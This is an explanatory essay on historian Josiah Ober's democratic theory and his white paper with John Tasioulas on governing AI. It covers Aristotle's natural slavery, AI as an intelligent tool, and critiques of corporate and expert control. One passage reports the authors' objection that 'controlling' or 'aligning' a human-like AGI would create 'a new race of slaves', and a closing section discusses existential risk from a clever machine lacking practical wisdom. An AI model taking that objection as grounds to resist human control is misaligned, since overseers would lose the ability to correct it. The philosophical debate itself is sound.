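# Josiah Ober on democratic self-government and the governance of AI

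## How did a historian of Athens come to argue about AI?

Josiah Ober is an American historian of ancient Greece and a political theorist at Stanford University. Most of his work is about democratic Athens, where ordinary citizens ran the state, and what modern democracies can learn from it. Since 2021 he has also lectured and written on the ethics of artificial intelligence. He argues that people live well only if they share in governing themselves, that citizens must therefore govern AI, and that AI could help them to rule. He makes this case most fully in *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (2024), a white paper written with John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher who directs the Institute for Ethics in AI at the University of Oxford.

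### Athens and the meaning of democracy

Ober came to study democracy more or less by accident. In 1983, when he was an assistant professor at Montana State University with a tenure deadline coming, the Greek government refused him permission for archaeological fieldwork. He needed another project, and according to Stanford University's *Josiah Ober’s mission to revitalize democracy and civic education* (2025), he went back to some notes on Demosthenes, a wealthy Athenian orator who spoke in public against the privileges of the wealthy. The resulting book, *Mass and Elite in Democratic Athens* (1989), is about how elite and ordinary citizens managed to share a state. Princeton hired him soon afterwards, and he moved to Stanford in 2006.

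Of Ober's books, *Demopolis* (2017) matters most for his later views on AI, because in it he defines democracy as collective self-government by citizens. He calls the stripped-down version "basic democracy" and separates it from liberalism, which puts individual freedom at the centre of politics. The Athenians governed themselves long before anyone had worked out a liberal theory of rights, and a self-governing people can still be illiberal. But self-government has preconditions of its own, so Ober is not defending unlimited majority rule. In *The classical key to the AI revolution*, an essay for the magazine Engelsberg Ideas that draws on *Demopolis*, Tasioulas writes that these preconditions include the right to speak freely on political matters, limits on inequality, and access to education and information.

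In the white paper, Ober and Tasioulas call for participatory democracy, in which ordinary citizens themselves deliberate and decide rather than just vote for representatives. They argue that people who vote every few years and otherwise obey are too passive to count as citizens in Aristotle's sense, and that they live in something closer to an oligarchy.

In *The Civic Bargain* (2023), Ober and the historian Brook Manville argue that democracies survive as long as citizens keep bargaining with one another, accept that no bargain gives anyone everything, and teach the next generation to do the same. Ober said on *Episode 628* of the unSILOed Podcast that politics resembles buying a used car more than it resembles a football game.

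The rest of his vocabulary comes from Aristotle, the Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. *Flourishing* translates *eudaimonia*, which means living and doing well over a whole life by using human capacities excellently. Ober says that someone wired to a machine that produces constant pleasure would be happy in a thin sense but would not be flourishing. The *virtues* are the excellences, such as courage, justice and practical wisdom. Humans are *political animals*, meaning that they need a community and that they reason and talk together about what is good and just. Aristotle thought ants and bees were political animals too, since they produce goods in common, but they lack the reasoning and the talk. The *common good* is the set of conditions that let every member of a community flourish, rather than a sum of satisfied preferences. *Ruling and being ruled in turn* is Aristotle's formula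 for government among equals, in which citizens take turns holding office.

### A talk about servitude

Ober worked with computer scientists before he wrote about the ethics of AI. Stanford University's *Josiah Ober* page lists several publications in computing venues from 2017 onwards, including "Democracy by Design" (2018), on basic democracy and systems that organise their own governance. He came to AI ethics, however, through the subject of slavery.

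On 27 October 2021, Ober spoke at a workshop called "Against Modern Indentured Servitude", part of an international symposium on technology and society. In the edited transcript, *Human Flourishing, Servitude, and Why They Are Incompatible* (Ober 2022), he begins by setting aside harms such as whipping and sexual exploitation, which are plainly wrong. He then asks what is wrong with servitude if the master is kind and never interferes.

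Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner, political theorists of the neo-republican school, argue that even a kind master harms a servant, because the master could interfere at any moment and the servant must always be watchful and hold back in advance. Ober thinks they are on the right track but wants to go further. On Aristotle's account, servitude would harm the servant even if the master's kindness were certain to last. A person under permanent direction does not get to reason and speak with others, as an equal, about how they will all live, and using those capacities is part of flourishing. Consenting to servitude does not repair this loss. Aristotle thought that free people who spend their lives taking orders could become "slaves by practice", with the same deformed souls as if they had been slaves from the start.

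Ober applied this to any community, physical or virtual, in which someone at the top sets the rules. He added that it makes no difference if the master is "not evil" or piles up "likes", which sounds like a dig at Google and Facebook. He said the argument had obvious implications for reforming workplaces and social media platforms, but ended the talk without saying what the reforms would be.

That is quite a jump from slavery, since a worker can resign and a user can close an account. Ober would presumably reply that the harm lies in having no share in making the rules, even if people can leave, and his remarks on voluntary servitude suggest as much. But that argument condemns a very large part of ordinary life. When someone in the audience pointed out that academics consent to work in deeply hierarchical universities, Ober conceded that hierarchies of knowledge will remain in any democracy.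 He did not say which other hierarchies people can flourish under.

Ober brought AI into the talk through Aristotle's remark that nobody would need slaves if looms could weave and lyres could play by themselves. Ober observed that people now live in that imagined world, or are about to. They still need a great deal of work done, and Aristotle thought that constant menial work under a master corrupts whoever does it. So the machines must have a kind of intelligence that permanent subordination does not harm. In Ober's words, AI "must be permanently ruled over". He offered this as a philosophical road map for engineers and admitted that he had no idea how to build such a thing.

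### The slave by nature

He developed the comparison the following summer in "Ethics in AI with Aristotle", the inaugural annual lecture of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, which he gave at Trinity College on 16 June 2022. He said in the abstract that people who think about AI ethics draw mostly on analytic philosophy and science fiction, and he proposed adding ancient history. Enslaved people in Greece worked as labourers, prostitutes, bankers and government bureaucrats, and a stranger could not readily tell them from the free. Greeks faced questions now familiar from discussions of AI, such as whether an instrument has rights, what counts as mistreating one, whether it can be a friend, and what happens after its owner sets it free.

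Tasioulas chaired the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Josiah Ober* panel the next day. The respondents were Richard Sorabji, a historian of ancient philosophy; Hélène Landemore and Teresa Bejan, political theorists; and Armand D'Angour, a classicist. The institute posted a recording, but there appears to be no published text of the four respondents' objections.

Aristotle's doctrine of natural slavery is false, and Ober calls it repugnant. He is interested in how Aristotle arrived at it. The following account of Aristotle's reasoning combines the talk and the white paper.

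1. Citizens can flourish only if they have material security and the time to develop their virtues, and this takes a lot of labour.
2. Labour under another person's direction stunts the virtue of whoever performs it.
3. Tools that worked unaided would remove the problem, but in Aristotle's day no such tools existed.
4. There must therefore be humans whom such labour does not damage. They can follow reasons that someone else gives them, and carry out a complicated task on that basis, but they cannot deliberate about what to aim at or why. Direction by a master benefits them. These are the natural slaves, living tools that operate other tools.
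5. Nature has put no mark on them. They talk, feel pleasure and pain and have some virtues, and an observer cannot tell them from anyone else.

The argument goes wrong at the fourth step. Aristotle's just city needed workers whom servitude could not wrong, so he concluded that such workers existed. Ober and Tasioulas say that he "willed them into being" despite everything he knew about actual slaves. The fifth step makes the error very hard to catch, because a master who doubted the theory could not check it against the person in front of him.

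In his 2021 talk, Ober said that Aristotle had thought the second step "perhaps not unreasonably". In the white paper three years later, he and Tasioulas rejected it, arguing that work under direction can be a source of achievement and friendship, even if much work has been degrading. If labour need not corrupt people, a good society does not need to replace human labourers completely, and the case for AI at work becomes a case for improving people's jobs and handing dangerous or demeaning tasks to AI.

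Ober and Tasioulas draw from Aristotle's failure the positive idea that AI should be an *intelligent tool*, one that extends human capacities without replacing their use. People use such a tool only after they have decided what is worth pursuing and set limits on how to pursue it. Ober and Tasioulas compare it to bronze casting, which let sculptors make new kinds of art without being creative itself. They also quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wanted "intelligent tools, not colleagues", and add that AI should not be a friend, lover or fellow citizen either. The Cosmos Institute, which supported the white paper, took up the idea in *Tool or Tyrant* and added the worry that depending on tools is itself a risk, since a good life needs them but cannot come from them.

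The definition fits a translation program well, but it fits an AI agent less well. Aristotle's slave followed a path that the master had chosen, while an agent receives a goal and works out many of the steps itself.

Ober and Tasioulas also argue that developers should not try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the full range of human intellectual abilities. If someone did build it, nobody could rightly use it as a tool, even with the power to do so, because a machine with human-like reason would probably have moral standing of its own, and perhaps rights. They therefore dislike talk of "controlling" AGI or "aligning" it with human purposes, which they say treats the task as creating "a new race of slaves". Ober had seen the danger in 2021, when he said that a machine with a truly human sort of intelligence would be open to the same corruption as a person.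 He treated it then as a design problem for philosophers and engineers to solve together, but by 2024 he advised against building such a machine.

A member of the 2021 audience asked Ober a version of the question of how anyone would know they had built such a being. The questioner said that the capacity natural slaves lack must come in degrees, yet Aristotle had drawn a sharp line between slave and master. Ober answered with the slaves by practice, people who become slavish through a lifetime of obedience. His answer describes how a person might move along the scale, but it does not identify the point at which using a being as a tool becomes wrong.

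The white paper does better, up to a point. Ober and Tasioulas say that a being with human reason can question whether any goal is worth pursuing, answer challenges to its choices, and do the right thing because it is right. They hold that existing systems do none of this. They also expect machines to simulate virtue more and more convincingly, which they treat as all the more reason to insist on the difference. This brings them uncomfortably close to the Greek master, who also dealt with beings that talked and planned, and who also placed their defect somewhere that behaviour did not reveal.

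Ober and Tasioulas have a decent reply. A Greek master had every reason to think that his slave's mind was like his own, since the two shared a species and a human way of life. A language model shares neither with us and produces text by computing likely continuations of other text, so its fluent speech is weaker evidence of a mind than a person's. They quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan making much the same point, and the reply looks sound for GPT-4 and the other models they were considering.

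It does not support much more than that, because they do not rule out that later machines will have real understanding and real practical reason, and they think it unlikely that those machines would have anything like a human nature. If reason can exist without a human body and upbringing, their absence cannot show that a machine lacks reason. Some of the evidence is also dated. They point to spectacular errors that no normal human would make, but models have improved a great deal since June 2024, which weakens that argument.

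The objection therefore stands, since a rule against building AGI is hard to obey when developers approach it in small steps and nobody can say which step is the last permissible one. The history of natural slavery supports a more modest conclusion, that motives deserve suspicion. Aristotle's ideal city needed workers who could serve without being wronged, and that need led him to believe they existed. A society that comes to depend on cheap, tireless, intelligent machines will have the same reason to believe that they can serve without being wronged, whether or not it is true.

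### The Lyceum Project

Ober and Tasioulas turned the Oxford conversation into a joint project and named it after the Lyceum, Aristotle's school in Athens. They announced it in a blog post on 27 May 2024. *Why AI Needs Aristotle* briefly sets out the core of the framework, though it uses the term "intelligent instruments" where the white paper has "intelligent tools". The white paper followed on 17 June. In it they thank six organisations for their support: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the World Human Forum, the Cosmos Institute, the Greek research centre Demokritos, Tasioulas's institute at Oxford, and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

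A conference followed three days later at the Athens Conservatory, close to the site of the Lyceum. Over 440 people attended, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Lyceum Project* page. The speakers included Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, and the computer scientist Constantine Daskalakis. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis also spoke and backed the idea of an annual global conference on AI ethics in Athens. Tasioulas had already served on Mitsotakis's advisory committee on AI, and Ober's chair at Stanford honours the prime minister's father, Constantine Mitsotakis, also a former prime minister.

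The white paper does not say who wrote each part, but the footnotes give a fair idea of whose earlier work each part draws on. Ober's work informs the account of political animals, the separation of democracy from liberalism, the history of Athens, and the argument that large, diverse groups can judge well. The pages on natural slavery cite his Oxford lecture. Tasioulas's work informs the treatment of human rights, the criticism of games as a substitute for work, and the proposed right to a human decision, which would let people refuse or appeal certain decisions by machines. The two overlap on the subject of work, since Ober and Manville had written a book on democratic companies in 2003. The white paper also cites *Open Democracy* (2020), by Landemore, one of the respondents of 2022, for its model of citizens' councils chosen by lottery.

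There appears to be no talk or interview by Ober on AI from 2025 or 2026. His public work in those years has been about Athens and civic education. In 2025 he won a Balzan Prize of 750,000 Swiss francs, half of which must go to research involving younger scholars, according to the Hoover Institution (2025), the Stanford policy centre where he is a senior fellow. In *Acceptance Speech*, Ober (2025) named his plan the Phyle Project, after the stronghold from which Athenian democrats set out to restore their government following the coup of 404 BC. He said he hoped it would help restore participatory democracy, and he did not mention AI. The announcement of his April 2026 lecture at Princeton, *Why Democracy Needs Civics in the Academy*, does not mention AI either. However, an undated Hoover Institution biography lists Aristotelian ethics and the regulation of AI as his work in progress.

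## Why does Ober think people must govern themselves to live well?

Ober's case for self-government starts from the kind of animal a human is and ends with a demand that most existing democracies do not meet. As Ober and Tasioulas present it in the white paper, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Humans are political animals, who depend on one another and reason together, in language, about what is just.
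2. A human life goes well only if the person can freely use these capacities for sociability, reason and communication.
3. A political community exists to secure the conditions in which each and every member can flourish.
4. People use all these capacities together, on the questions that concern everyone, when they govern themselves.
5. A community that serves its purpose must therefore be a participatory democracy.

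### Capacities, cages and the neutral state

Ober tries to list only human capacities that Aristotle's opponents would also accept. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch, in *What Makes Democracy Intrinsically Valuable*, that he had looked for common ground between Aristotle and Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who wrote *Leviathan* to refute Aristotle's politics. Both credit humans with reason and language. Ober argues, more controversially, that both also credit them with the ability to build and thrive in large, complex societies. But Hobbes recommended an absolute sovereign, so agreement about human capacities is not enough to justify democracy.

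Fitch asked about aggression and collective violence, which are just as human. Ober replied that it would be wrong to pretend that humans have no inherent traits merely because people have abused appeals to nature. That is true, but it does not explain why reason is on the list and aggression is not. Ober and Tasioulas's explanation is that any account of human nature already involves judgements about what a good human life is. This makes the first premise partly a moral claim, which people with different morals can reject.

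To support the second premise, Ober offered the example of a cat that has warmth, shelter and petting but spends its whole life in a small cage. It never jumps or pounces, and anyone who has lived with a cat will agree that it is not flourishing. Ober thinks that people whose ruler ignores their views are in much the same position. But a cage prevents nearly everything cats do, while the subject of a mild autocrat can still run a business, sing in a choir and argue about justice over dinner. The analogy therefore assumes what Ober needs to prove about politics.

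The premise about the purpose of a political community conflicts with the liberalism of John Rawls, the American philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls held that a state should stay neutral between views of the good life, much as it stays neutral between religions. Ober and Tasioulas reply that there is no single good life to impose. Knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure all matter, no common scale ranks them, and a research scientist and a care worker can both live well. They add that virtue requires free choice, because someone who does the right thing only under threat is not acting virtuously. A state can therefore do little to produce virtue by force. They place themselves with John Stuart Mill and Joseph Raz, liberals who wanted the state to promote flourishing and counted freedom as a large part of it.

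This addresses the fear that a state will force everyone to live the same way. It addresses Rawls's worry about fairness less fully, because a government can favour a way of life through schools and taxes as well as through the police. A nun who regards politics as a distraction from God would still have to pay taxes that promote active citizenship.

Ober gives a better answer in his earlier work *Demopolis*, which describes an imaginary state whose residents accept the burdens of self-government because it benefits them as a group and individually. They want security, welfare and no tyrant, perhaps for quite different reasons. Ober told Fitch that one resident might hate domination, another might want to be left alone, and a third might find a tyrant's parades intolerable. Residents who decline the duties of citizenship can stay and are protected by the law, but they may have to pay higher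 taxes because they benefit from others' work. A follower of Rawls could accept much of this, since the higher tax is justified by fairness to contributors rather than by a theory of the good life.

Ober was also franker about the tension before the white paper. In an interview about *Demopolis*, he told Charette and Stone that Rawls's strong liberalism and strong self-government are very hard to combine. A society can look for a good balance between rights and self-rule, but it cannot maximize both.

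### From needing a community to needing a share in ruling it

The argument is weakest where it moves from "people need a community" to "people need a share in ruling it". Aristotle's claim that only a beast or a god could live well outside a community is plausible, but a community can provide food, friends, education and fair courts to people who have no say in its laws. People who work in a hospital or play in an orchestra also have plenty of chances to reason, talk and cooperate.

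Aristotle is an awkward case for the claim that people need a share in ruling to flourish. He lived for most of his life in Athens as a resident foreigner, without the rights of a citizen. Ober and Tasioulas count his choice to live there in democracy's favour, since he "voted with [his] feet" whatever his theoretical doubts. But he enjoyed the benefits of democratic Athens without ever sharing in its rule, and it is hard to believe that the founder of the Lyceum did not flourish there.

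Ober's best reply is that an orchestra decides how to play a symphony, whereas citizens decide what is just for everyone. On Aristotle's account, the ability to reason about justice is what makes humans more political than bees. A defender of kindly autocracy could answer that subjects may discuss justice as much as they like, so long as someone else decides. But Aristotle also says that nobody deliberates "about things that it is impossible for him to do". Ober and Tasioulas quote this remark to attack the idea that technological change is inevitable, but it helps here too, because it implies that subjects who argue about laws they cannot change are not deliberating.

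That reply shows that people who have no share in ruling miss a real good that is hard to get elsewhere, but not that their lives fail. The pluralism that Ober and Tasioulas use against Rawls makes this stronger claim harder to defend, because if good lives can differ so much, it is unclear why all of them must include politics.

Aristotle's life in Athens is an objection to the white paper, in which Ober and Tasioulas write that humans "will fail to flourish" without the opportunity to exercise their defining capacities, and that active membership of a political community provides that opportunity. Ober sometimes makes more careful claims, to which Aristotle's life is no objection. He told Fitch that people who choose to live under a tyrant lose "certain goods available only through practicing democracy". Ober (2012), in *Democracy's Dignity*, argues only that lives go "relatively better"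 under self-government.

### Was Aristotle a democrat?

Aristotle was not a democrat by most standards. He thought that in the democracies of his day the poor ruled in their own interest, as the rich did in oligarchies. Ober and Tasioulas point out that he ranked democracy above oligarchy and tyranny, but he regarded all three as corrupt. He also excluded most people from citizenship. He believed that women were not properly equipped to deliberate about the common good, and he defended natural slavery.

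Ober and Tasioulas reply that Aristotle's framework survives the correction of these errors. They are right about women and slaves, whom Aristotle excluded because he held false beliefs about who can deliberate. Without those beliefs, his own premises would include everyone. He defined political rule as the government of free and equal people, and he began his inquiries from widely held opinions, which suggests some trust in ordinary judgement.

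His distrust of democracy needs a different answer, because it does not depend on a mistake about anyone's abilities. Even a majority of perfectly rational citizens can plunder a minority. Ober and Tasioulas accept this danger and would make the preconditions of self-government, such as free political speech, hard to repeal by majority vote. Ober also argues from history that Athens learned to restrain itself. The Athenians did some terrible things, such as executing the generals who had won the sea battle of Arginusae. Ober told Charette and Stone that such incidents were not the norm, and that after the crises of the late fifth century BC the citizens limited what ordinary meetings of the Assembly could do. He thinks this shows that a democracy can limit its own power without a liberal theory of rights. Athens is only one case, but its democracy lasted long enough to provide some evidence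 for his view.

### Pooling what citizens know

Ober also defends democracy by its results, independently of the claim about flourishing. This defence draws on Aristotle's *Politics* (book 3, chapter 11), which compares a large group of decision-makers to a shared meal. A dinner to which many people bring dishes can be better than one that a single person provides, and a varied group can likewise draw on more kinds of experience than a few experts can. Aristotle adds that the person who lives in a house sometimes knows more about it than the architect. Ober and Tasioulas conclude that, under the right conditions, a large and diverse body of well-educated citizens is better able to reach correct decisions on important public matters than any small body of experts.

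A standard modern explanation of how crowds get things right comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose that voters face a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, that each has a 60 per cent chance of getting it right, and that they judge independently. A majority of three voters will be right about 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98 per cent of the time. But if each voter has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority of 101 will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Political questions also seldom come with two options already defined.

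Ober (2013), in *Democracy's Wisdom*, proposes Relevant Expertise Aggregation, a middle way between adding up independent guesses and relying on deliberation. For example, a city deciding whether to build a fleet needs knowledge of ships, money and the enemy. People who know about each subject speak on it. The other citizens need not master shipbuilding, but they must judge the speakers' reputations and arguments before they vote, possibly among several options. Ober argues that voters with minimal competence can choose well this way, on an agenda they set themselves and in time to act.

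He bases the model partly on Athens. According to Ober and Tasioulas, between 6,000 and 8,000 citizens attended a meeting of the Assembly. Few spoke, but the crowd shouted down speakers it thought inexpert, while the presiding citizens listened for a proposal that could win wide support. The final show of hands was often close to unanimous. In *Epistemic democracy in classical Athens*, Ober takes a further condition from the social scientist Scott Page, in whose model groups judge better when their members are individually sophisticated and see things differently. Ober argues that Athenian institutions made citizens more sophisticated without making them all think alike.

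This depends on voters being able to tell who knows what. Ober and Tasioulas say that the Assembly's procedures encouraged "virtuous cascades", in which support gathered behind the option that people widely regarded as best. But someone with a good reputation who sounded convincing and had poor judgment could also start a cascade.

For modern evidence, Ober and Tasioulas cite research linking democracy with economic growth, respect for human rights, and the absence of famines and of wars between democracies. These findings are mostly about countries where people elect representatives, which Ober and Tasioulas describe as oligarchies in disguise. They are good evidence against dictatorship, but much weaker evidence on whether citizens should rule directly.

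### Treating citizens as adults

Ober's other defence concerns the process of deciding. In his 2012 article, he defines dignity as an equal high standing, which means that nobody may humiliate citizens by treating them as inferiors or infantilise them by treating them as children who cannot make choices. Adults take risks, sometimes badly, and they need the information to do so. Ober writes that democracy is illusory when citizens live in "equal tutelage", voting only on options that a paternalistic elite has already approved as safe.

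The article is mainly about why democracy needs dignity. People who expect humiliation keep quiet, so they are not governing themselves. But Ober says democracy also supports dignity, and he uses a small game to explain how self-governing citizens protect one another. A powerful man can humiliate a weaker citizen or respect him. If he humiliates the citizen, a rival can prosecute him or look away. If the rival prosecutes, the people decide the case.

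Ober gives each outcome a score for each player and reasons backwards from the last decision. The people score 3 if they convict and −2 if they acquit, so they convict. The rival gains 4 from winning the case and loses 2 by ignoring the offence, so he prosecutes. The powerful man would lose 5 by being convicted and gains 2 if he behaves and receives public honours, so he behaves. Ober chose the scores, so the game illustrates his theory but doesn't prove it. In the game, the weaker citizen's safety depends on his fellow citizens' power to convict as jurors, and he would lose that safety under a kind ruler who abolished the courts.

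In the white paper, Ober and Tasioulas argue directly from dignity to democracy. They accept that some citizens are cleverer, more virtuous or more expert than others. But they hold that everyone eligible for citizenship has reached a threshold of rational capacity, and that respecting this capacity means letting people deliberate and decide. Leaving political choices to judges or central bankers, they argue, treats citizens as children. On this view, a democratic decision can be legitimate even when there is reason to think it is poor or in some ways unjust.

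The threshold is a sensible idea, and existing states already use it when they give a professor of economics and a school-leaver one vote each. But it establishes less than Ober and Tasioulas want. Citizens who can elect and remove a parliament are not obviously being treated as children. A person can hand a decision to a surgeon or a solicitor without loss of dignity, and it is not clear why voters cannot do something similar with a central bank. Ober's answer, as he gave it to Fitch, is that citizens may delegate authority only if they remain able to take it back, which includes being able to legislate for themselves. That would justify citizens keeping the ability to rule directly, but it would not require them to rule all the time.

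### If a machine judges better

Both defences assume that the alternative to rule by citizens is rule by other people. When the white paper appeared in June 2024, Ober and Tasioulas could fairly say that machines were not serious candidates to rule. They denied that existing systems could question their own goals, and wrote that large language models lacked anything approaching common sense. But they also called it foolhardy to set limits in advance on what AI could do.

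AI systems have improved a great deal since then, notably in mathematics. Mathematics differs from politics in that a theorem comes with a fixed goal and a computer can check the proof, while no computer can check a housing policy that way. Progress in mathematics therefore doesn't settle whether a machine can weigh one goal against another. But it does make it unwise to base the case for democracy on machines' lack of intelligence.

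Neither Ober nor Tasioulas has argued what this implies for Ober's two defences. The defence by results rests on comparing democracy with its alternatives, so a new alternative can change the conclusion. Ober told Fitch that no small group can claim expertise across all areas of policy, which is a good argument against rule by a committee of economists but a much weaker one against rule by a system trained on the writings of every profession. Citizens still know what it is like to live under a government's decisions, as tenants know what it is like to live in their house. But an architect can ask the tenants, and a machine could ask every citizen without giving any of them a vote. The analogy of the shared meal shows that a good government must learn from its citizens, but not that they must make the decisions.

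Self-government can still be partly defended by its results. Ober and Tasioulas hold that many ethical questions have a range of acceptable answers, because people can reasonably balance values such as mercy and deterrence in different ways. Within that range there is no best answer for a machine to find, so citizens lose nothing by choosing for themselves. A very capable machine might still be better than citizens at identifying which answers fall outside the range.

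The defence by process holds up much better. Meeting the threshold of rational capacity doesn't depend on how a citizen compares with others, so a citizen who met it in 2024 still meets it now, however clever machines have become. Ober and Tasioulas quote an example from the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt and his co-author Roger Hampson, in which a soldier who defuses a bomb has courage but a robot doing the same job has none. Anyone who cares only about results will rightly send the robot. But if taking part in government is good for the people who do it, they miss that good when a machine governs in their place.

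The difficulty is how much people might lose by governing themselves. Suppose that a machine's health policy would save thousands more lives a year than the citizens' own policy. Ober and Tasioulas say that poor decisions can be legitimate, but they do not say how poor, and at some point most people would give up a vote to save their children. Ober admits a trade-off of this kind in a footnote to his 2012 article. He says that a law requiring seat belts does not seriously compromise a driver's dignity, because the imposition is slight and the benefit obvious. Citizens could hand many decisions to a capable machine for the same reasons, one at a time, until they had very little left to decide.

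## Why does he oppose leaving AI to experts and companies?

A society could stop governing itself by handing its decisions to machines or to other people. In their 2024 white paper, Ober and Tasioulas were more worried about it handing them to people, specifically the executives who build AI and the specialists who advise governments about it. Tasioulas later took this argument further, speaking only for himself, in his essay for Engelsberg Ideas.

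### The coming wave

Ober and Tasioulas object to the common description of AI as unstoppable because it hides the fact that people are making choices, and hides who those people are. They think these choices mostly enrich a powerful few at the expense of everyone else. The white paper's example of such language is *The Coming Wave* (2023), in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, compares AI to a tidal wave and calls exponential change inevitable. Ober and Tasioulas recall that politicians once talked about globalisation in the same way.

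They are equally critical of the optimistic view that new technology is bound to make everyone richer. They rely on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue from a thousand years of history that technology spread prosperity only when societies steered it away from serving a narrow elite.

A chief executive could reply that the choices exist but that a single company has little choice, because its rivals will carry on if it stops. In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh describes executives who say the technology could be catastrophic while racing to make it more powerful. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slowdown. People in a race behave this way when each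 would like everyone to slow down but nobody wants to go first, though it may also look like hypocrisy.

The wave metaphor is a fair description of how things look from inside one company, but it doesn't fit the whole industry well, since governments could impose a rule on all the companies at once. The race therefore supports the view that these choices belong to politics, though it also makes them harder to carry out because the companies are not all in one country.

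### Companies that govern

Ober and Tasioulas want democracy to extend beyond parliaments to the running of large technology companies. These companies are rich and powerful, and some also do work that looks like governing. For example, a social media platform makes and enforces rules about speech when it decides which posts to remove.

Tasioulas writes in *Engelsberg Ideas* that companies control vast quantities of data, maintain digital infrastructure, and play a part in law enforcement, elections and border control. He adds that they set standards that bind other people, for example when they design the risk-assessment tools that courts use in bail decisions. Diez (2026) similarly complains in *Frontier Politics* that the leading AI labs act almost like states but are free from democratic oversight.

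The comparison with government is weaker when people can easily go elsewhere. A newspaper also decides what to publish, and hardly anyone thinks its readers should vote on the front page. But a rejected writer can try another newspaper, while someone removed from a dominant platform may have nowhere comparable to go. The case for public control is strongest where leaving is hardest, and it applies to an AI company only to the extent that people come to depend on its models in the same way.

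Tasioulas's main example is Meta's Oversight Board, a group of around two dozen experts that reviews the company's decisions. He asks why such a small and homogeneous body should settle what human rights require of a company with users all over the world. The board considers only free speech, and he doubts that a more democratic body would have accepted that limit. Such a body might have asked about the company's content moderators, many of them poorly paid workers in the Global South who spend their days looking at violent images. He adds that people in different cultures can reasonably interpret a company's duties differently, so deciding what those duties are is closer to making law than applying it, and the people affected should take part.

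He is right about the moderators. But a platform's users are not a people with shared institutions and a habit of compromise, and a worldwide vote could easily be harsher on an unpopular minority than two dozen experts would be. Tasioulas's own conditions for democracy, such as free political speech, would also have to bind the users.

Ober and Tasioulas also reject two ideas that suit the companies. One is that ethics means self-regulation, which they call a travesty of Aristotle, who thought that law helps to educate a community. The other is that AI is so new that lawmakers must start from scratch. Companies would be left free while everyone waited for the new rules, and would then have a large influence on them. Ober and Tasioulas would first extend existing law on matters such as intellectual property, human rights and decisions by public bodies, and they expect no separate "law of AI",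 just as there is no "law of the horse".

### Safety as a job for specialists

Ober and Tasioulas cite the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, as a prominent example of the problem with governments treating every AI issue as a matter of safety. Safety usually means preventing death and injury, so this framing draws attention away from privacy, discrimination and working conditions. It also discourages people from asking what good a system is supposed to do, which they need to know to judge which risks are worth taking.

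Ober and Tasioulas also object that the word makes political questions look technical. A government can leave toasters to engineers because everyone agrees that a toaster should not catch fire. But people disagree about how much safety to give up for efficiency or fairness, and Ober and Tasioulas deny that anyone is an expert on that. An engineer may be best able to estimate the chance of an accident, but has no special authority to accept that chance on everyone's behalf.

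The Bletchley summit is a rather mild example. Many technology companies attended, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, conducted a friendly interview with the billionaire Elon Musk. But Ober and Tasioulas admit that the final declaration went well beyond safety, mentioning human rights and the United Nations' development goals. They also accept that the word "safety" may have made it easier for China to attend. The summit is therefore better evidence that the wrong people were invited than that safety displaced other values.

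### Experts, strongmen and judges

Technocracy is rule by experts who do not answer to citizens. Ober and Tasioulas think that technocracy and authoritarian populism strengthen each other. When experts take some matters out of democratic politics, angry voters turn to a strongman who claims to speak for the "real people". Others, alarmed by the strongman, then call for more rule by experts. In Engelsberg Ideas, Tasioulas says that experts should be "on tap, not on top".

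The spiral is plausible, but neither the white paper nor the essay offers much evidence for it. Some of Tasioulas's own figures suggest another cause. He writes that US national income grew by 61 per cent between 1980 and 2014, while the income of the poorest half grew by 1 per cent and that of the top 1 per cent tripled. He also says that majority opinion does not correlate with US policy once researchers control for what the richest tenth want. If that is right, many populist voters may be angry because government serves the rich, not because experts run it, and giving citizens power over central banks would not necessarily help them.

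Ober and Tasioulas object to judges filtering citizens' choices, but they also want to make some norms hard for a majority to overturn. They do not say who would decide whether a law breaks those norms, a job that judges do in most countries with entrenched rights.

They could distinguish between a court protecting citizens' ability to decide, as when it stops a government from censoring its critics, and a court deciding for them, as when it strikes down a housing policy. This distinction works well for free speech but badly for another norm on their list, which rules out economic inequalities so gross that some citizens cannot take part in politics on a suitably equal footing. A court that enforced that norm would be ruling on taxes and wages.

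Ober could adapt a practice from ancient Athens that would suit his views. An Athenian could prosecute the proposer of an unlawful decree, and a large jury of ordinary citizens, chosen by lot, heard the case. A modern state could let citizens' juries, advised by lawyers, enforce its entrenched norms. But jurors may share the prejudices of the majority they are supposed to restrain. Judges may share them too, but Ober and Tasioulas's objection to judges is still too sweeping for their own constitution, because a society that wants to protect unpopular people has some reason to keep a few officials who do not need to be popular.

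### Is the danger exaggerated?

Ober and Tasioulas say that the worry about existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity, "cannot be dismissed" but is "seriously over-hyped" relative to nearer problems such as injustice, damage to democracy and the loss of good work. They are sceptical about AI killing everyone when no human wanted it to, but they call deliberate misuse by terrorists or authoritarian governments a serious threat.

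They argue that the scenario depends on disputed forecasts of how AI will develop, and how soon. They also doubt that a machine with the full range of human abilities would be morally obtuse enough to exterminate humanity to make paper clips, as in a well-known thought experiment. They think much of the worry comes from two dubious ethical theories: utilitarianism, which tells people to maximise total welfare, and "long-termism", which gives people who might live thousands of years from now the same weight as the living.

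The point about paper clips is hard to reconcile with the rest of the white paper. Aristotle distinguished cleverness, which finds effective means to any goal, from practical wisdom, which also judges whether the goal is worth having. Ober and Tasioulas say that AI researchers are pursuing cleverness and neglecting practical wisdom. But a very clever machine with no practical wisdom is what the pessimists fear, and it could be dangerous without being AGI in Ober and Tasioulas's demanding sense. The point about ethics is also weak, because people don't have to be utilitarians to object to a catastrophe that would kill people who are alive now.

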